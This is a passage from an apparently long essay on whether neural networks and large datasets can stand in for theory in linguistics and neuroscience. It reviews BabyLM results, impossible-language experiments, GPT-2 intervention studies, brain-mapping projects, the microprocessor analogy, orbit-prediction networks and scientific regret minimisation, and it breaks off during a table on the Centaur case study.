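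The main test of grammar is BLiMP, a set of 67,000 sentence pairs, each with one grammatical and one ungrammatical sentence. A model scores a point when it gives the grammatical sentence a higher probability, so guessing would score 50%. *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax* (Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon, 2026) compared the best models from several years of this work.

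| Learner | Words of training text | BLiMP score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 100 million | 75% |
| GPT-BERT, the best model | 10 million | 81% |
| GPT-BERT | 100 million | 86% |
| Individual people | – | about 90% |
| Majority vote of 20 people | – | 96% |

These are good scores for so little text. Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues (2025) report in *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* that some entries did about as well on BLiMP as a Llama model with 70 billion parameters, which was trained on trillions of words. Most of what BLiMP measures therefore seems learnable from the number of words a child encounters, and the remaining gap between models and people can't be due only to a shortage of text.

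However, BLiMP mostly covers constructions that appear in any large body of text, while the argument from the poverty of the stimulus concerns rarer ones. For example, many Americans can shorten "Who do you want to invite?" to "Who do you wanna invite?", but they can't shorten "Who do you want to win?" to "Who do you wanna win?" On a test of such constructions, GPT-2 scored only 65% after training on 10 million words.

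GPT-2 did even worse on Chomsky's favourite example, yes-or-no questions. To turn "The dog that is barking is hungry" into a question, an English speaker moves the second "is" to the front. A child who had heard only simple sentences might think the rule is to move the first one, which would give "Is the dog that barking is hungry?" The correct rule is to move the verb of the main clause, which depends on the sentence's structure rather than its word order. Bazin and colleagues report that GPT-2 did barely better than guessing on such questions, whether it was trained on 10 million or 50 million words. Aditya Yedetore and colleagues also trained networks on 9.6 million words from recordings of conversations with children, and the networks did not learn the structural rule.

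Networks can learn that rule under other conditions. In 2018 Thomas McCoy and colleagues found that networks trained to turn statements into questions adopted the rule based on word order. In a 2025 study cited by Futrell and Mahowald, Kabir Ahuja and colleagues used the same data but changed what the networks had to predict, and these networks learned the rule based on structure. The experiment shows that a learner doesn't need built-in grammar to choose the correct rule. But the data were not speech to children, as Bazin and colleagues note, so it doesn't show that the speech children hear would be enough.

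Bazin and colleagues conclude that BabyLM has not refuted the argument from the poverty of the stimulus. They add, surely rightly, that the models' failures don't prove that universal grammar is necessary. A failure by one kind of network is little evidence about other kinds, and ten years ago researchers took a failure at verb agreement to be more fundamental than it was. Futrell and Mahowald warn against assuming that today's models are the best possible. Their warning is a good reason to keep experimenting, but it isn't evidence of what the experiments will show.

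### How unlike children the models are

Even a perfect BabyLM score would not show how children learn. The third challenge let entrants train a model on the same 100 million words up to ten times, whereas a child hears most sentences once. The training text also differs from what children hear. In the second challenge, only about 10% of the winning entry's training text was speech directed at children, and much of the rest was educational web pages and text written by a language model.

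The kind of text makes surprisingly little difference. GPT-2 scored the same on BLiMP after training on 4.3 million words of conversation with children as it did after training on the same amount of Wikipedia. In another study, though, it learned somewhat better from a child-oriented mixture than from Wikipedia. Bazin and colleagues argue that a good model of a child should be sensitive to the difference between these kinds of text, and that networks and children must therefore learn differently. Nobody knows how well a child would learn grammar from Wikipedia, which weakens this argument. Bazin and colleagues themselves mention that Tsimane children in Bolivia hear very little speech directed at them.

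Scores for "human-likeness", which Charpentier and colleagues added in 2025, give more direct evidence. The tests check, for example, whether people read more slowly at words to which a model gave a low probability, and whether a model and people produce the same past tense for an invented verb such as "veed". In the contest limited to 10 million words, the model that won on language tasks scored 58.3 on those tasks but only 8.4 on human-likeness. The winner on human-likeness scored 31.5 on that measure and 53.2 on language tasks. In the other contests, models that did better on language tasks also tended to score higher on human-likeness, so the two goals don't always conflict. Still, a researcher who chose a model of children by its language scores alone could choose a poor one.

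The fourth BabyLM challenge, in 2026, adds a contest in English, Dutch and Chinese (BabyLM, 2026). The range of languages matters because universal grammar is supposed to explain how children learn any human language, and most of the evidence so far comes from English.

### Impossible languages

Chomsky also argues against treating language models as models of people because they can learn languages that people can't. No known language forms questions by reversing the words of a sentence, or marks a verb as plural by putting an ending exactly four words later. Many linguists think children could not learn such a language in the normal way. In 2023 Chomsky, Ian Roberts and Jeffrey Watumull wrote in The New York Times that programs like ChatGPT are "incapable of distinguishing the possible from the impossible". If a network learns any language equally well, its success with English doesn't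 explain why human languages are the way they are. Critics of Centaur made a similar argument about people who could not exist.

Kallini, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2024), in *Mission*, tested the claim by rewriting the BabyLM text according to unnatural rules and training a small version of GPT-2 on each result. They trained five models for each language, from different random starting points. The table shows what some of the rules would do to "They clean his very messy bookshelf". (The actual rules mostly moved tokens, the words and pieces of words that GPT-2 reads.)

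| Rule | Result | How GPT-2 did |
|---|---|---|
| A new random order for every sentence | messy They his bookshelf clean very | worst |
| A fixed reordering within each group of three | his They clean bookshelf very messy | somewhat worse than on English |
| Reverse the whole sentence | bookshelf messy very his clean They | slightly worse than on the control |
| Put a plural marker four words after the verb | They clean his very messy bookshelf P | barely worse than on the control |

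The controls for the last two rows were versions of English with similar extra markers, so that the markers alone could not explain any difference. Kallini and colleagues measured each model's learning by its perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely options at each step. If a model gives the correct next token a probability of one in eight every time, its perplexity is 8. In all three families of languages, the model trained on English or the control had the lowest perplexity.

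A perfect model would predict reversed English exactly as well as English, because the probability of a sequence can be calculated from either end. The probability of "green ideas" is the probability of "green" times the probability of "ideas" after "green", and it is also the probability of "ideas" times the probability of "green" before "ideas". A perfect model would do equally well on English altered by any other reversible rule. When GPT-2 predicts such a language less well, the difficulty comes from its inductive bias and not from the text. Random shuffling makes the text itself harder to predict, because ten different words have 3,628,800 possible orders and no learner could predict which one a shuffle will produce.

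In *Studies with impossible languages falsify LMs as models of human language* (2025), Jeffrey Bowers, the critic of Centaur, and Jeff Mitchell use this weakness to argue that the languages GPT-2 had difficulty learning were simply more complex or random, and that it learned several others almost as easily as English. In 2020 they had shown that an older kind of network could learn verb agreement even from partly reversed sentences. Futrell and Mahowald, who both worked on the 2024 experiments, reply that every impossible language was harder to learn than English. Both descriptions are accurate, but the differences were smallest for the counting rules, which are the best test of what linguists mean by an impossible language.

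GPT-2's preference for the more natural counting rule was clearer in a second test, which covered only the markers. Kallini and colleagues calculated each marker's surprisal, the negative logarithm of its probability, which is also the score used for Centaur's predictions but here is measured in bits. Surprisal was lowest when the marker came right after the verb. The models also learned to predict the marker four words later, though less well, so any bias GPT-2 has against counting is mild. The researchers suspect it comes from a general preference for patterns among neighbouring words, which would suit English without being specific to language.

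The follow-up studies disagree. Xiulin Yang and colleagues, in *Anything Goes?* (2025), tried the method in other languages and found that GPT-2 could largely distinguish a real language from altered versions of it, though not all the real languages were easier for it than all the impossible ones. Ziv, Lan and Chemla, in *Biasless Language Models Learn Unnaturally* (2025), took Wikipedia text in nine languages, including Finnish, Hebrew and Russian, and altered each in six ways. The real language was easier in only 28 of the 54 comparisons, against 27 expected by chance. When they reversed whole sentences, or swapped the first and third words, GPT-2 learned the altered version at least as easily as the real one in seven of the nine languages.

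Ziv and colleagues also found that GPT-2 had more trouble with ordinary Russian and Italian than with any impossible version of the other seven languages. This does little damage, because Russian text may be hard to predict for reasons unrelated to universal grammar, such as its many word endings. The 54 comparisons within languages are more serious. Ziv and colleagues divided the text into tokens differently, used different training settings, and seem to have trained only one model for each version, so their result doesn't overturn the earlier one. They admit that the settings could have affected the outcome, but their argument that a preference supposed to explain human language shouldn't be so fragile seems fair.

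A newer experiment points the other way again. *Large Language Models and Impossible Language Acquisition* (2026) reports that a small GPT-2 reached an average error of 0.83 on natural text, 1.63 on text with an unnatural rule for negation and 1.81 on reversed text (lower is better). These differences are large, but they add little evidence because they come from one training run per language.

It is also uncertain how well people would learn an impossible language, since nobody can raise a child in one. The nearest evidence is a 2003 study by Mariacristina Musso and colleagues, in which adults learned real and impossible rules of Italian. As Futrell and Mahowald point out, the adults learned both about equally fast and well. Defenders of universal grammar cite the same study because the two kinds of rule engaged different parts of the brain. If the test is whether impossible rules are harder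 to learn, the adults failed it too, although adults may solve such rules as puzzles, which infants can't do.

Kallini and Christopher Potts suggest a more gradual approach in *Language models as tools for investigating the distinction between possible and impossible* (2025). Researchers would start with languages that everyone agrees are possible or impossible, adjust the design of their networks until they separate the two groups, and eventually use the networks to judge doubtful cases. This risks circularity, because a network adjusted to agree with linguists provides no independent evidence that the linguists are right. To provide such evidence, the network would have to predict something new about people, such as which of two unfamiliar rules they find harder to learn, and experimenters would have to test the prediction.

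For now, these experiments refute Chomsky's absolute claim, because some networks learn some impossible languages less easily, but they do not establish that networks share children's biases. Futrell and Mahowald argue only that networks show a learner's biases can be soft preferences, many of them useful for other tasks, instead of strict limits on which grammars it can consider. They accept that children's biases may still be innate, and even specific to language. Their conclusion is much weaker than Piantadosi's, and the evidence supports it much better.

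### Changing a network's internal states

In his argument about a program that perfectly imitates a speaker, Hornstein assumed that nobody could understand how the program worked. Some AI researchers have agreed that such understanding is difficult. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of deep learning, said in 2018 that if simple rules could explain how a network recognises a pedestrian, someone would have solved the problem of recognising pedestrians long before. But researchers can do experiments on networks that they could never do on a human speaker.

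Kallini and colleagues ran a four-step experiment to find out how their models kept track of singular and plural. In their control language, a marker after each verb shows whether the subject is singular (S) or plural (P), as in "The boy clean S" and "The boys clean P".

1. Give the model "The boys clean" and record the numbers inside it at every layer and every word.
2. Give it "The boy clean", for which it should predict S.
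3. Replace the numbers at one layer and one word with those recorded from the plural sentence.
4. Check whether the model now considers P more likely than S.

If it does, the replaced numbers carried the information that the subject was plural. This is a real intervention, carried out inside the model.

In about the first three of GPT-2's twelve layers, the swap worked at the subject. In later layers, it worked at the last word before the marker. The model therefore stores whether the subject is singular or plural at the subject itself, then passes that information to the position where it predicts the marker. Models trained on the two counting languages learned the same method, but more slowly. In the control language, the swaps worked almost every time after about 1,500 training steps.

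This finding covers only a small piece of grammar in a small network, but it contradicts the idea that such models are black boxes by nature. It is also a better kind of evidence than the correlations between Centaur and brain scans, because it identifies what information the model uses and not just what it contains. The explanation is still incomplete, since it shows where the information travels but not how the network recognises the subject or why training leads to this solution.

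Other researchers have used similar methods on harder constructions. In "What did the dog chase?", the listener has to connect "what" with the empty place after "chase", where the object would normally be. Linguists call this a filler–gap dependency and think that questions and relative clauses ("the cat that the dog chased") share it. Futrell and Mahowald describe a 2025 study in which Sasha Boguraev, Potts and Mahowald intervened on language models and found shared structure across such constructions. Networks trained mainly to predict text seem to have learned a generalisation that linguists had proposed decades earlier. If this holds up, it supports those linguists and counts against Hornstein's view that deep learning gets the organisation of language wrong.

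Researchers often search for structure in a network by training a second program to read the network's internal numbers. If that program is powerful enough, it can produce the structure itself, so researchers may find structure that the network doesn't have. Futrell and Mahowald mention recent work on this problem, and they doubt that anyone will find a neat textbook algorithm inside a network or a brain.

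Even a complete account of GPT-2 would explain only GPT-2. The linguist Philip Resnik asks why anyone should expect aliens who had learned English by reading to process it as people do. Futrell and Mahowald answer by comparing sharks, which find prey by sensing electricity, with dolphins, which use echoes. A scientist who had studied only dolphins would learn a lot from sharks about which parts of the dolphin's method are necessary for hunting and which are peculiar to dolphins, but she would still have to study dolphins to learn how they hunt. In the same way, the path that Kallini and colleagues traced through GPT-2 gives psychologists a hypothesis to test on people, for example about whether listeners keep in mind that a subject is singular or plural until they hear the verb, or recall it only then.

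The researchers who trace these paths also depend on linguistic theory, which Big Data was supposed to make unnecessary. Kallini and colleagues knew to swap "boy" for "boys" because grammarians had worked out what a subject is and that verbs agree with it. Futrell and Mahowald say that none of their work on language models would have been possible without linguistics, and that anyone who tried to do without its concepts would have to reinvent them.

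## Large-scale brain data, and the same approach tried on systems already understood

Researchers can read and replace every number inside GPT-2, but nobody has recorded every neuron in a living mammal's brain. In 2012 a group of scientists proposed the Brain Activity Map, a plan to develop the necessary tools and record every spike (the brief electrical pulse with which a neuron signals) from every neuron in a brain. They argued that much of what a brain does depends on large groups of neurons acting together, which researchers can't see by recording a few at a time. Scientific American's *Neuroscientists Weigh In on Obama's BRAIN Initiative* quotes a supporter who hoped the project would let researchers "see the whole screen".

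### Recording every neuron

Partha Mitra, a neuroscientist at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory, called the goal incoherent in Scientific American's *What's Wrong with the Brain Activity Map Proposal* (2013). Because spikes depend on what an animal sees and does as well as on its neurons, researchers would also have to record every stimulus and movement, then repeat the exercise for animals with different histories. Even then they would know only what particular brains had done, when they want to know what a brain would do in any circumstances. Mitra compared this to taping every English sentence a person says, which wouldn't mean that the tape recorder knows English.

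Mitra thought the laws of brain activity depend on how neurons are connected and how individual cells work, so scientists should study those instead. He also noted that physicists worked out the laws of heat before they understood the motion of molecules, and suggested that the study of memory, attention and language could play a similar part in neuroscience. In *How to Study Brains* (2013), Hornstein was delighted that Mitra used the linguists' distinction between what speakers know and what they happen to say, and added that "big data by itself cannot substitute for theory".

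The comparison to a tape recorder is fair for the recordings themselves, but a model trained on them might predict how neurons would respond to something the animal has never seen. The complete map of a brain's connections that Mitra wanted would also be an enormous dataset.

The European Union launched the Human Brain Project in 2013. Its founder, Henry Markram, said it could simulate the human brain at the level of cells within a decade. Scientific American's *Scientists Tried to Re-create an Entire Human Brain in a Computer* reports that the project involved about 500 scientists, received €607 million and ended in 2023 without such a simulation. In 2014 its leaders cut much of its research on cognition, and many neuroscientists protested. Nearly 800 signed an open letter, according to Nautilus' *The Big Problem with Big Science Ventures*.

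The project did produce useful results, including detailed maps of about 200 brain regions and a 5-million-neuron model of part of the hippocampus, an area important for memory. Its researchers also began a trial with 356 epilepsy patients to test whether a computer model of each patient's brain can help surgeons find where seizures start. *Independent expert report*, from the project's own offshoot EBRAINS, announced a favourable verdict from outside experts. Yves Frégnac, a member of the project, was less satisfied, saying "I don't see the brain; I see bits of the brain".

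This failure is weak evidence about what enough data could do, because the project never had enough. Mitra had warned that its scientists lacked the necessary information about human circuits and were extrapolating from rodents. But more data would not have fixed the problem raised by David Hansel, a neuroscientist outside the project, who complained that it had no list of reasonable questions to answer.

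The Cognitive Neuroscience Society's *Watch the Debate* (2018) summarises a conference session in Boston on this dispute, titled "Big Data Versus Big Theory". The computer scientist Alona Fyshe spoke for data, saying that people who have it don't need a strict theory that puts them "in a corner". The neuroscientist Eve Marder warned that anyone who models huge numbers of neurons must either leave out biological detail or end up with a model that nobody understands. The psychologist Gary Marcus defended theory with the example of Gregor Mendel, who inferred the existence of genetic factors from the traits of pea plants, so later biologists knew what to look for inside cells. Jack Gallant, who studies brain scans, called the debate silly and said the real question was whether theory or data was currently holding the field back. His question is more useful than the one in the session's title,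 because the answer can differ from one part of neuroscience to another.

### Brain scans and differences between people

One part of the field had a severe shortage of data. Many researchers scan people's brains and look for correlations between a brain feature, such as the thickness of the cortex at one spot, and a trait such as intelligence or anxiety. In *Reproducible brain-wide association studies require thousands of individuals*, Marek, Tervo-Clemmens and colleagues (2022) examined how many people such studies need. Brain-mapping studies often use about 25 people, according to the University of Minnesota's *Accurate Brain Imaging Studies Require Large Sample Sizes*. Marek and colleagues analysed three datasets with about 50,000 people in total.

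The correlations were tiny. Ignoring the sign, the median was 0.01, and only 1% were above 0.06. The largest correlation that replicated in a second sample was 0.16, which accounts for less than 3% of the variation in a trait.

Small studies can't measure correlations like these. With 25 people, a correlation has to reach about 0.40 to be significant at the usual 0.05 threshold. If the true correlation is 0.06, any significant result from a study of that size will be more than six times too large or in the wrong direction. Researchers who repeat the study will then probably find no significant correlation. To have an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.06, they would need about 2,200 people, and more if they tested many brain features at once.

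Spisak, Bingel and Wager (2023), in *Multivariate BWAS can be replicable with moderate sample sizes*, agreed that researchers need large samples when they test one brain feature at a time. Multivariate methods instead combine weak signals from many parts of the brain into a single prediction. With these methods and one high-quality dataset, they got replicable predictions of five out of six traits from samples of 75 to 500 people. But it is harder to tell from a combined score which parts of the brain matter, or whether any of them causes the trait.

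Winkler, Pine and Linke (2022) objected that larger samples of poor measurements would only make "trivial, negligible effects" statistically significant. They would rather see new ways of measuring brain tissue and more reliable tests of behaviour. Meehl and Lykken's data on students in Minnesota illustrate a similar point, since almost every variable correlated weakly with every other.

A different design can also reduce the number of people needed. To find out which areas respond to faces, a researcher can show each person faces and houses and compare the two scans. Most differences between people don't affect this comparison, and the effect is often large enough for 25 people to be plenty. Marek thinks the correlational studies are still worth doing. In Technology Networks' *Stats Study Reveals Reason for Replication Crisis in Neuroscience*, he says researchers should do them only in the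 largest available dataset and report every effect size.

### A cubic millimetre of mouse brain

In 1979 Francis Crick wrote that it was no use asking for "the exact wiring diagram for a cubic millimetre of brain tissue" and the firing of all its neurons. Bae, Baptiste and colleagues (2025) came close to producing this in *Functional connectomics spanning multiple areas of mouse visual cortex*. Their dataset, MICrONS, covers about a cubic millimetre of one mouse's visual cortex.

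They first recorded about 75,000 neurons while the mouse watched videos, including clips from films and sports. Then they cut the tissue into nearly 28,000 slices, photographed almost all of them with electron microscopes over six months, and used neural networks to trace the cells from slice to slice. The result includes more than 200,000 cells and half a billion synapses, the junctions where neurons pass signals. It doesn't quite meet Crick's description, because the recordings cover only excitatory neurons, the kind that tend to make other neurons fire, and people are still correcting mistakes in the automatic tracing.

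Ding, Fahey and colleagues (2025), in *Functional connectomics reveals general wiring rule in mouse visual cortex*, used the data to test an old idea, often summarised as "neurons that fire together, wire together". Neurons that respond alike may be connected merely because they are close to each other, so the researchers compared connected pairs with pairs in which a fibre from one neuron came within five thousandths of a millimetre of the other without forming a synapse.

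The connected pairs responded more similarly, even when the two neurons were in different layers or areas of the cortex. Connection was related to what the neurons responded to but, once the researchers had allowed for closeness, not to where in the mouse's field of view they responded. This finding is new and fairly general, and nobody could have made it without a huge dataset. But Ding and colleagues were testing a hypothesis from the 1940s, and they had to devise the right comparison.

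They also needed to know how the neurons would respond to far more videos than anyone could show a mouse, so they used a neural network that simulates them. Wang, Fahey and colleagues (2025) describe the network in *Foundation model of neural activity predicts response to new stimulus types*. It predicts each neuron's activity from the video and the mouse's eye movements, pupil size and running speed. They trained the main part on 900 minutes of recordings from eight mice, then kept it fixed and fitted the rest to new mice.

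They scored the network by the correlation between its predictions and the real responses, adjusted so that a perfect model would get 1. With less than 30 minutes of data from a new mouse, it scored above 0.65, which networks trained on that mouse alone needed over an hour of data to reach. It also predicted responses to moving dots and other artificial patterns, although it was trained only on natural videos. For the 11% of neurons most sensitive to a pattern's angle, it typically predicted the angle each neuron responded to most strongly to within 4°. Wang and colleagues attribute most of their improvement over earlier models to more data.

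Mitra's tape recorder could not do any of this. The network predicts what would happen if the mouse saw something else, which is a question about an intervention. But it can answer such questions only about what the mouse sees and does. Its internal units don't correspond to particular neurons, so it can't predict what would happen if someone silenced a group of cells or cut a connection. It also doesn't explain how the mouse's circuits produce the responses. As with Centaur's match with brain activity, good predictions don't show that the network works the way the brain does.

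A network like this is probably most useful for choosing experiments. *Functional bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex receptive fields*, published in 2026, describes a procedure called an inception loop:

1. Show a mouse 5,100 photographs and record its neurons.
2. Train a network to predict how each neuron responds to an image.
3. Use the network to design very different images that should all excite a particular neuron.
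4. Show those images to the same mouse and check whether the real neuron responds.

Researchers can show a mouse only a limited number of pictures, but they can try millions on the network and then show the mouse the most informative ones. Their results suggest that many neurons need a fixed pattern in one part of their field of view but tolerate variations in another. The researchers then applied a similar analysis to MICrONS and found that neurons that tolerate more variation tended to receive signals from neurons that tolerate less. David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel had proposed a similar hierarchy decades earlier to explain how some neurons respond to a line wherever it appears.

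The fourth step is essential, since an image may excite a simulated neuron only because of a mistake in the network. This step lets researchers use a black-box network to find a hypothesis without having to trust the network.

### A microprocessor as a laboratory animal

Nobody knows how a mouse's cortex works, so nobody can check whether an analysis has explained it correctly. Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, avoided this problem by analysing the MOS 6502, a chip used in the Apple I computer and the Atari games console. Jonas told Science News (*What Donkey Kong can tell us about how to study the brain*) that the chip differs from anything in biology because "we understand it on every level".

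They simulated all 3,510 of the chip's transistors and treated three games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, as its behaviours. They could record every transistor at every moment, as the planners of the Brain Activity Map hoped to do with neurons, and remove any transistor to see what happened. The table gives the results of the standard analyses they tried.

| Analysis | What it found | What it missed |
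|---|---|---|
| Sort transistors into types by their wiring | several types | the chip has only one kind of transistor, which it uses in different circuits |
| Remove one transistor at a time | some transistors that only one game needs | they do simple jobs, such as helping to add numbers |
| Compare activity with the brightness of the screen | transistors that seem to respond to brightness | the ones examined don't control brightness directly |
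| Correlate pairs of transistors | mostly weak correlations, as in brains | what the transistors do together |
| Average the activity in each region | rhythms like those in brain recordings | what the chip is computing |
| Test whether one region's past helps to predict another's activity | some real influences between parts of the chip | other real influences |
| Reduce all the activity to a few patterns | the clock that keeps the chip in step, and signals for using memory | how the chip carries out instructions |

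The second row is the most worrying. Removing a single transistor stopped all three games in 1,560 cases and made no difference in 1,565. The other 385 transistors mattered to only one or two games. A neuroscientist who found that one of them was necessary only for Donkey Kong might call it a Donkey Kong transistor, although it contains nothing specific to that game. It is part of a circuit that only Donkey Kong needs, at least in the part of each game that Jonas and Kording simulated.

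Jonas and Kording had complete data, so collecting more would not have helped. They also ran the kind of experiment that the causal hierarchy theorem shows to be more informative than observation. But none of their methods uncovered the chip's levels of organisation, in which transistors form simple logic gates, the gates form circuits for adding and storing numbers, and those circuits carry out a program. *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* states in its abstract that current methods may fail to produce meaningful understanding "regardless of the amount of data".

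It helps to know what a system is for. Poeppel and Adolfi (2020), in *Against the Epistemological Primacy of the Hardware*, use the example of barn owls, which find prey in the dark by sound. A group of neurons in the owl's brain receives signals through fibres of different lengths, which delay them by different amounts. Someone who knows that a sound reaches one ear slightly before the other can guess that these neurons compare the arrival times. Without that knowledge, someone who had mapped the fibres could spend a long time trying to work out what they are for.

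One objection to the chip study is that chips are not brains. The Wu Tsai Neurosciences Institute's *Can we reverse engineer the brain like a computer?* points out that nobody knows whether a brain has a neat hierarchy of parts like a chip's. At the 2018 debate, Gallant said that software and hardware are intertwined in the brain but not in a computer. The rules of Donkey Kong, for example, are in a program outside the chip, so nobody should expect to find them in its transistors. Brains store what they learn in their own connections, and damage to particular areas can leave people unable to recognise faces while they still recognise most other things. Removing parts may therefore reveal more about a brain than about a chip.

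The games were also poor experimental tasks. Psychologists try to design tasks that isolate one ability, and a program that only added two numbers might have revealed much more about the chip than Space Invaders did.

These objections are good reasons not to conclude that neuroscientists' methods fail on brains, but they don't show that the methods succeed. A neuron's activity, like a transistor's, can vary with the brightness of an image without helping to represent brightness. Engineers' knowledge of the chip exposed the mistake of treating such a correlation as representation, but neuroscientists have no comparable description of the brain. Jonas and Kording's recommendation to test methods on systems that people already understand seems sensible, whether or not the 6502 is the best choice.

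### Planets and the law of gravity

In a similar test, described in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) asked whether a neural network that predicts orbits as well as Kepler did would also discover the force that Newton used to explain them.

Researchers simulated ten million solar systems and trained a network about the size of GPT-2 to predict each planet's next position. Its predictions accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation in positions in new solar systems. They then retrained it slightly to predict the force on each planet, giving it the correct answer at 1% of the points on orbits in our own solar system. Its force predictions were poor, although the task should have been easy if the network had been using something like Newton's law.

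Next they retrained it to predict the strength of the force in thousands of solar systems, and used symbolic regression to find a formula that matched its answers. According to Newton, the force is proportional to *m*₁*m*₂/*r*², where *m*₁ and *m*₂ are the masses and *r* is the distance between them. Symbolic regression found a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems, and all were nonsense. One was cos(cos(2.19*m*₁)), which doesn't depend on distance. It recovered Newton's law every time from the answers of a much simpler method that received the true masses, positions and velocities.

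That comparison was a little unfair, because a planet's orbit reveals almost nothing about the planet's own mass. A heavy planet and a light one can follow the same path around the sun, though the force on the heavy one is greater. Vafa and colleagues allowed for this by giving the network the force at two points on each test orbit, from which it could have worked out the rest. They also trained another network on pairs of bodies with similar masses, which visibly move each other, and its formula was wrong too.

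They gave three language models of the time, including OpenAI's o3, a similar problem without telling them that the numbers were forces. Most of the models' answers were also poor, even though text about Newton's law is easy to find. The test was small, and newer models have long since surpassed the ones it used.

Vafa and colleagues trained networks to predict moves in the board game Othello, and the predicted moves were nearly always legal. When the researchers retrained one network to draw the board, it often put pieces in the wrong places, but the legal moves on its board were frequently the same as on the real one. This suggests that the network had learned roughly as much about the board as it needed to predict the next move. Learning to predict moves still helped one type of network judge which player had more pieces. It reached 96% accuracy, compared with 75% for an identical network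 without that training.

*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) argues that the orbit network failed because of how its designers set it up. They divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals and gave the network a separate symbol for each, so it had to learn from scratch which positions were close together. It never learned this well, and without accurate distances it could hardly calculate gravity. Liu and colleagues gave their own networks ordinary coordinates and added noise to the training data so that small errors would not build up.

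With these changes, a network that was given the last 100 positions predicted orbits well, but its method resembled Kepler's. Its internal numbers encoded the shape of each ellipse almost perfectly and the force less accurately. When Liu and colleagues gave a network only the last two positions, its internal numbers encoded the force almost perfectly.

A small calculation shows why. In suitable units, a planet circling the sun at a distance of 1 might be at (0.98, −0.20) and then, 0.2 units of time later, at (1, 0). If it continued in a straight line at the same speed, it would next reach (1.02, 0.20). Gravity pulls it towards the sun by about 0.2² × 1, or 0.04, so it reaches (0.98, 0.20) instead. With only two positions, calculating this pull is much simpler than working out the whole ellipse.

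This is a good answer to anyone who thinks networks trained on prediction can't learn the right causes. It is less helpful to Anderson, because data alone didn't determine which account of the orbits a network learned. Liu and colleagues chose two positions because they knew Newton's equation needs only two. They also searched the network for a force Newton had already described, and they admit that such a search requires knowing what to look for. Their test was also easier than Vafa and colleagues', because every planet orbited the same sun and the network never had to learn how the force depends on mass.

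The network that encoded Newton's force was also worse at predicting orbits. Small errors threw off its predictions, while the network that fitted ellipses could average them out over 100 positions. A researcher who compared the two networks only by their predictions would have rejected the one that encoded the force.

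## Using computation to write theories

Anderson expected data and computers to replace theories, and Hornstein denied that they could. Their dispute left out the possibility that computers might write theories people can read. Symbolic regression does this on a small scale. For example, it rediscovered expected utility from people's choices between gambles. Newer programs can write and revise whole models of behaviour. AI systems have also proved conjectures that had been open for decades, so their output can go beyond summaries of data. This doesn't make their workings a theory of the human mind.

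### Learning from predictable mistakes

A psychologist with a readable theory and a huge dataset might try to improve the theory by studying its worst mistakes, but many of these will be due to chance. Suppose 20% of people would choose a certain option in a problem, and 100 people are given that problem. The observed share will typically differ from 20% by about four percentage points. In a dataset of a million such problems, chance will put a few about 20 points off. Those problems will rank among the theory's worst mistakes even if the theory is right about them.

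Agrawal, Peterson and Griffiths (2019), in *Scaling up Psychology via Scientific Regret Minimization*, proposed comparing the theory with a black box instead of the raw data. Their method has six steps:

1. Train a neural network on the data without any psychological theory.
2. Fit a simple, readable model to the same data.
3. List the cases where the two models' predictions differ most.
4. Work out what these cases have in common, and add it to the readable model.
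5. Repeat until the two models predict about equally well.
6. Test any new effects in fresh experiments.

The method is called scientific regret minimisation because it concentrates on mistakes the theorist could have avoided. If *f* is the true share of people who make a choice, *g* the readable model's prediction and *y* the observed share, then

average of (*y* − *g*)² = average of (*f* − *g*)² + *σ*²

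where *σ*² is the noise in the observations. Adding more problems to the dataset doesn't reduce *σ*². It does improve the network, which can learn about one problem from others like it. Once the network's own errors are small enough compared with the noise, its disagreements with the theory are a better guide to the theory's faults than the data are. Agrawal and colleagues assumed they had reached this point when the network began to predict better than the readable model.

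They tried the method on the Moral Machine, an online experiment in which people decide whom a driverless car should kill. It collected about 40 million decisions, and they used the 15.2 million in which an empty car must hit one of two groups of pedestrians. Their readable model gives each group a total value, *v*. The model adds up a value for each person or animal in the group, then subtracts a penalty if saving the group means swerving and another if the group is crossing illegally. The probability of saving group 1 is e^*v*₁/(e^*v*₁ + e^*v*₂), which is 50% if the totals are equal and 73% if group 1's total is higher by one.

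The model's prediction was furthest from the data for a choice between four people and four pets. The model predicted that 11.5% of participants would kill the people, and the network predicted 16.8%, but 99.4% of the 649 participants were recorded as doing so. In 44 similar dilemmas, the recorded figure was between 11.3% and 25.5%. Agrawal and colleagues attributed the result to noise. Chance could hardly produce such a large deviation among 649 people, so the records are probably wrong, but the researchers were right not to change the theory because of this result.

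The model's biggest disagreements with the network were more informative. In these dilemmas, the car must either hit a person crossing illegally or swerve and hit an animal crossing legally. In one, the model predicted that 70% of participants would choose to kill the person. Only 30% did, and the network had predicted 27%. In the model, the penalties for swerving and crossing illegally had outweighed the difference in value between a person and an animal. Agrawal and colleagues therefore added a rule that humans come before animals. They also added rules for five other contrasts, such as young versus old.

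After four rounds of such changes, the readable model predicted 76.8% of decisions correctly, up from 75.6% and equal to the network. People disagree about many dilemmas, so even predictions based on a table of everyone's answers to each one would be correct only 80.4% of the time. The first round was partly a rediscovery, because the Moral Machine's designers had built all six contrasts into the experiment.

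Later rounds led to subtler effects, which Agrawal and colleagues tested on new participants after registering their predictions. People were less willing to save a criminal than any other human when the alternative was a dog. They also seemed to excuse children for crossing illegally, but not if an adult was with them. The idea about children predicted four differences, three of which were statistically significant.

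### The Centaur case study

Scientific regret minimisation normally requires a huge dataset on a single task. Binz and colleagues suggested that Centaur, which they had already trained on many tasks, could serve as the black box for small experiments. They tried this on a study in which fewer than 100 participants chose between two products after seeing which of four experts had rated each one positively. The experts were 90%, 80%, 70% and 60% reliable.

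The original study had considered three strategies. People might count the positive ratings, weight the ratings by reliability and add them up, or follow the most reliable expert who prefers one product to the other, which psychologists call take-the-best. Binz and colleagues asked the language model DeepSeek-R1 to explain the choices. One of its explanations was that people choose the product with more positive ratings and use the most reliable expert's rating to break ties.

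The table shows who did each step. AIC measures misfit, so lower is better. It equals twice the number of a model's adjustable settings, minus twice the logarithm of the probability the model gives to the data.

| Step | Who did it | AIC of the resulting predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Propose explanations in words | DeepSeek-R1 | – |
| Pick the two-step strategy and turn it into a formal model | the researchers | 181.7 |
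| Predict the same choices as a black box | Centaur | 72.5 |
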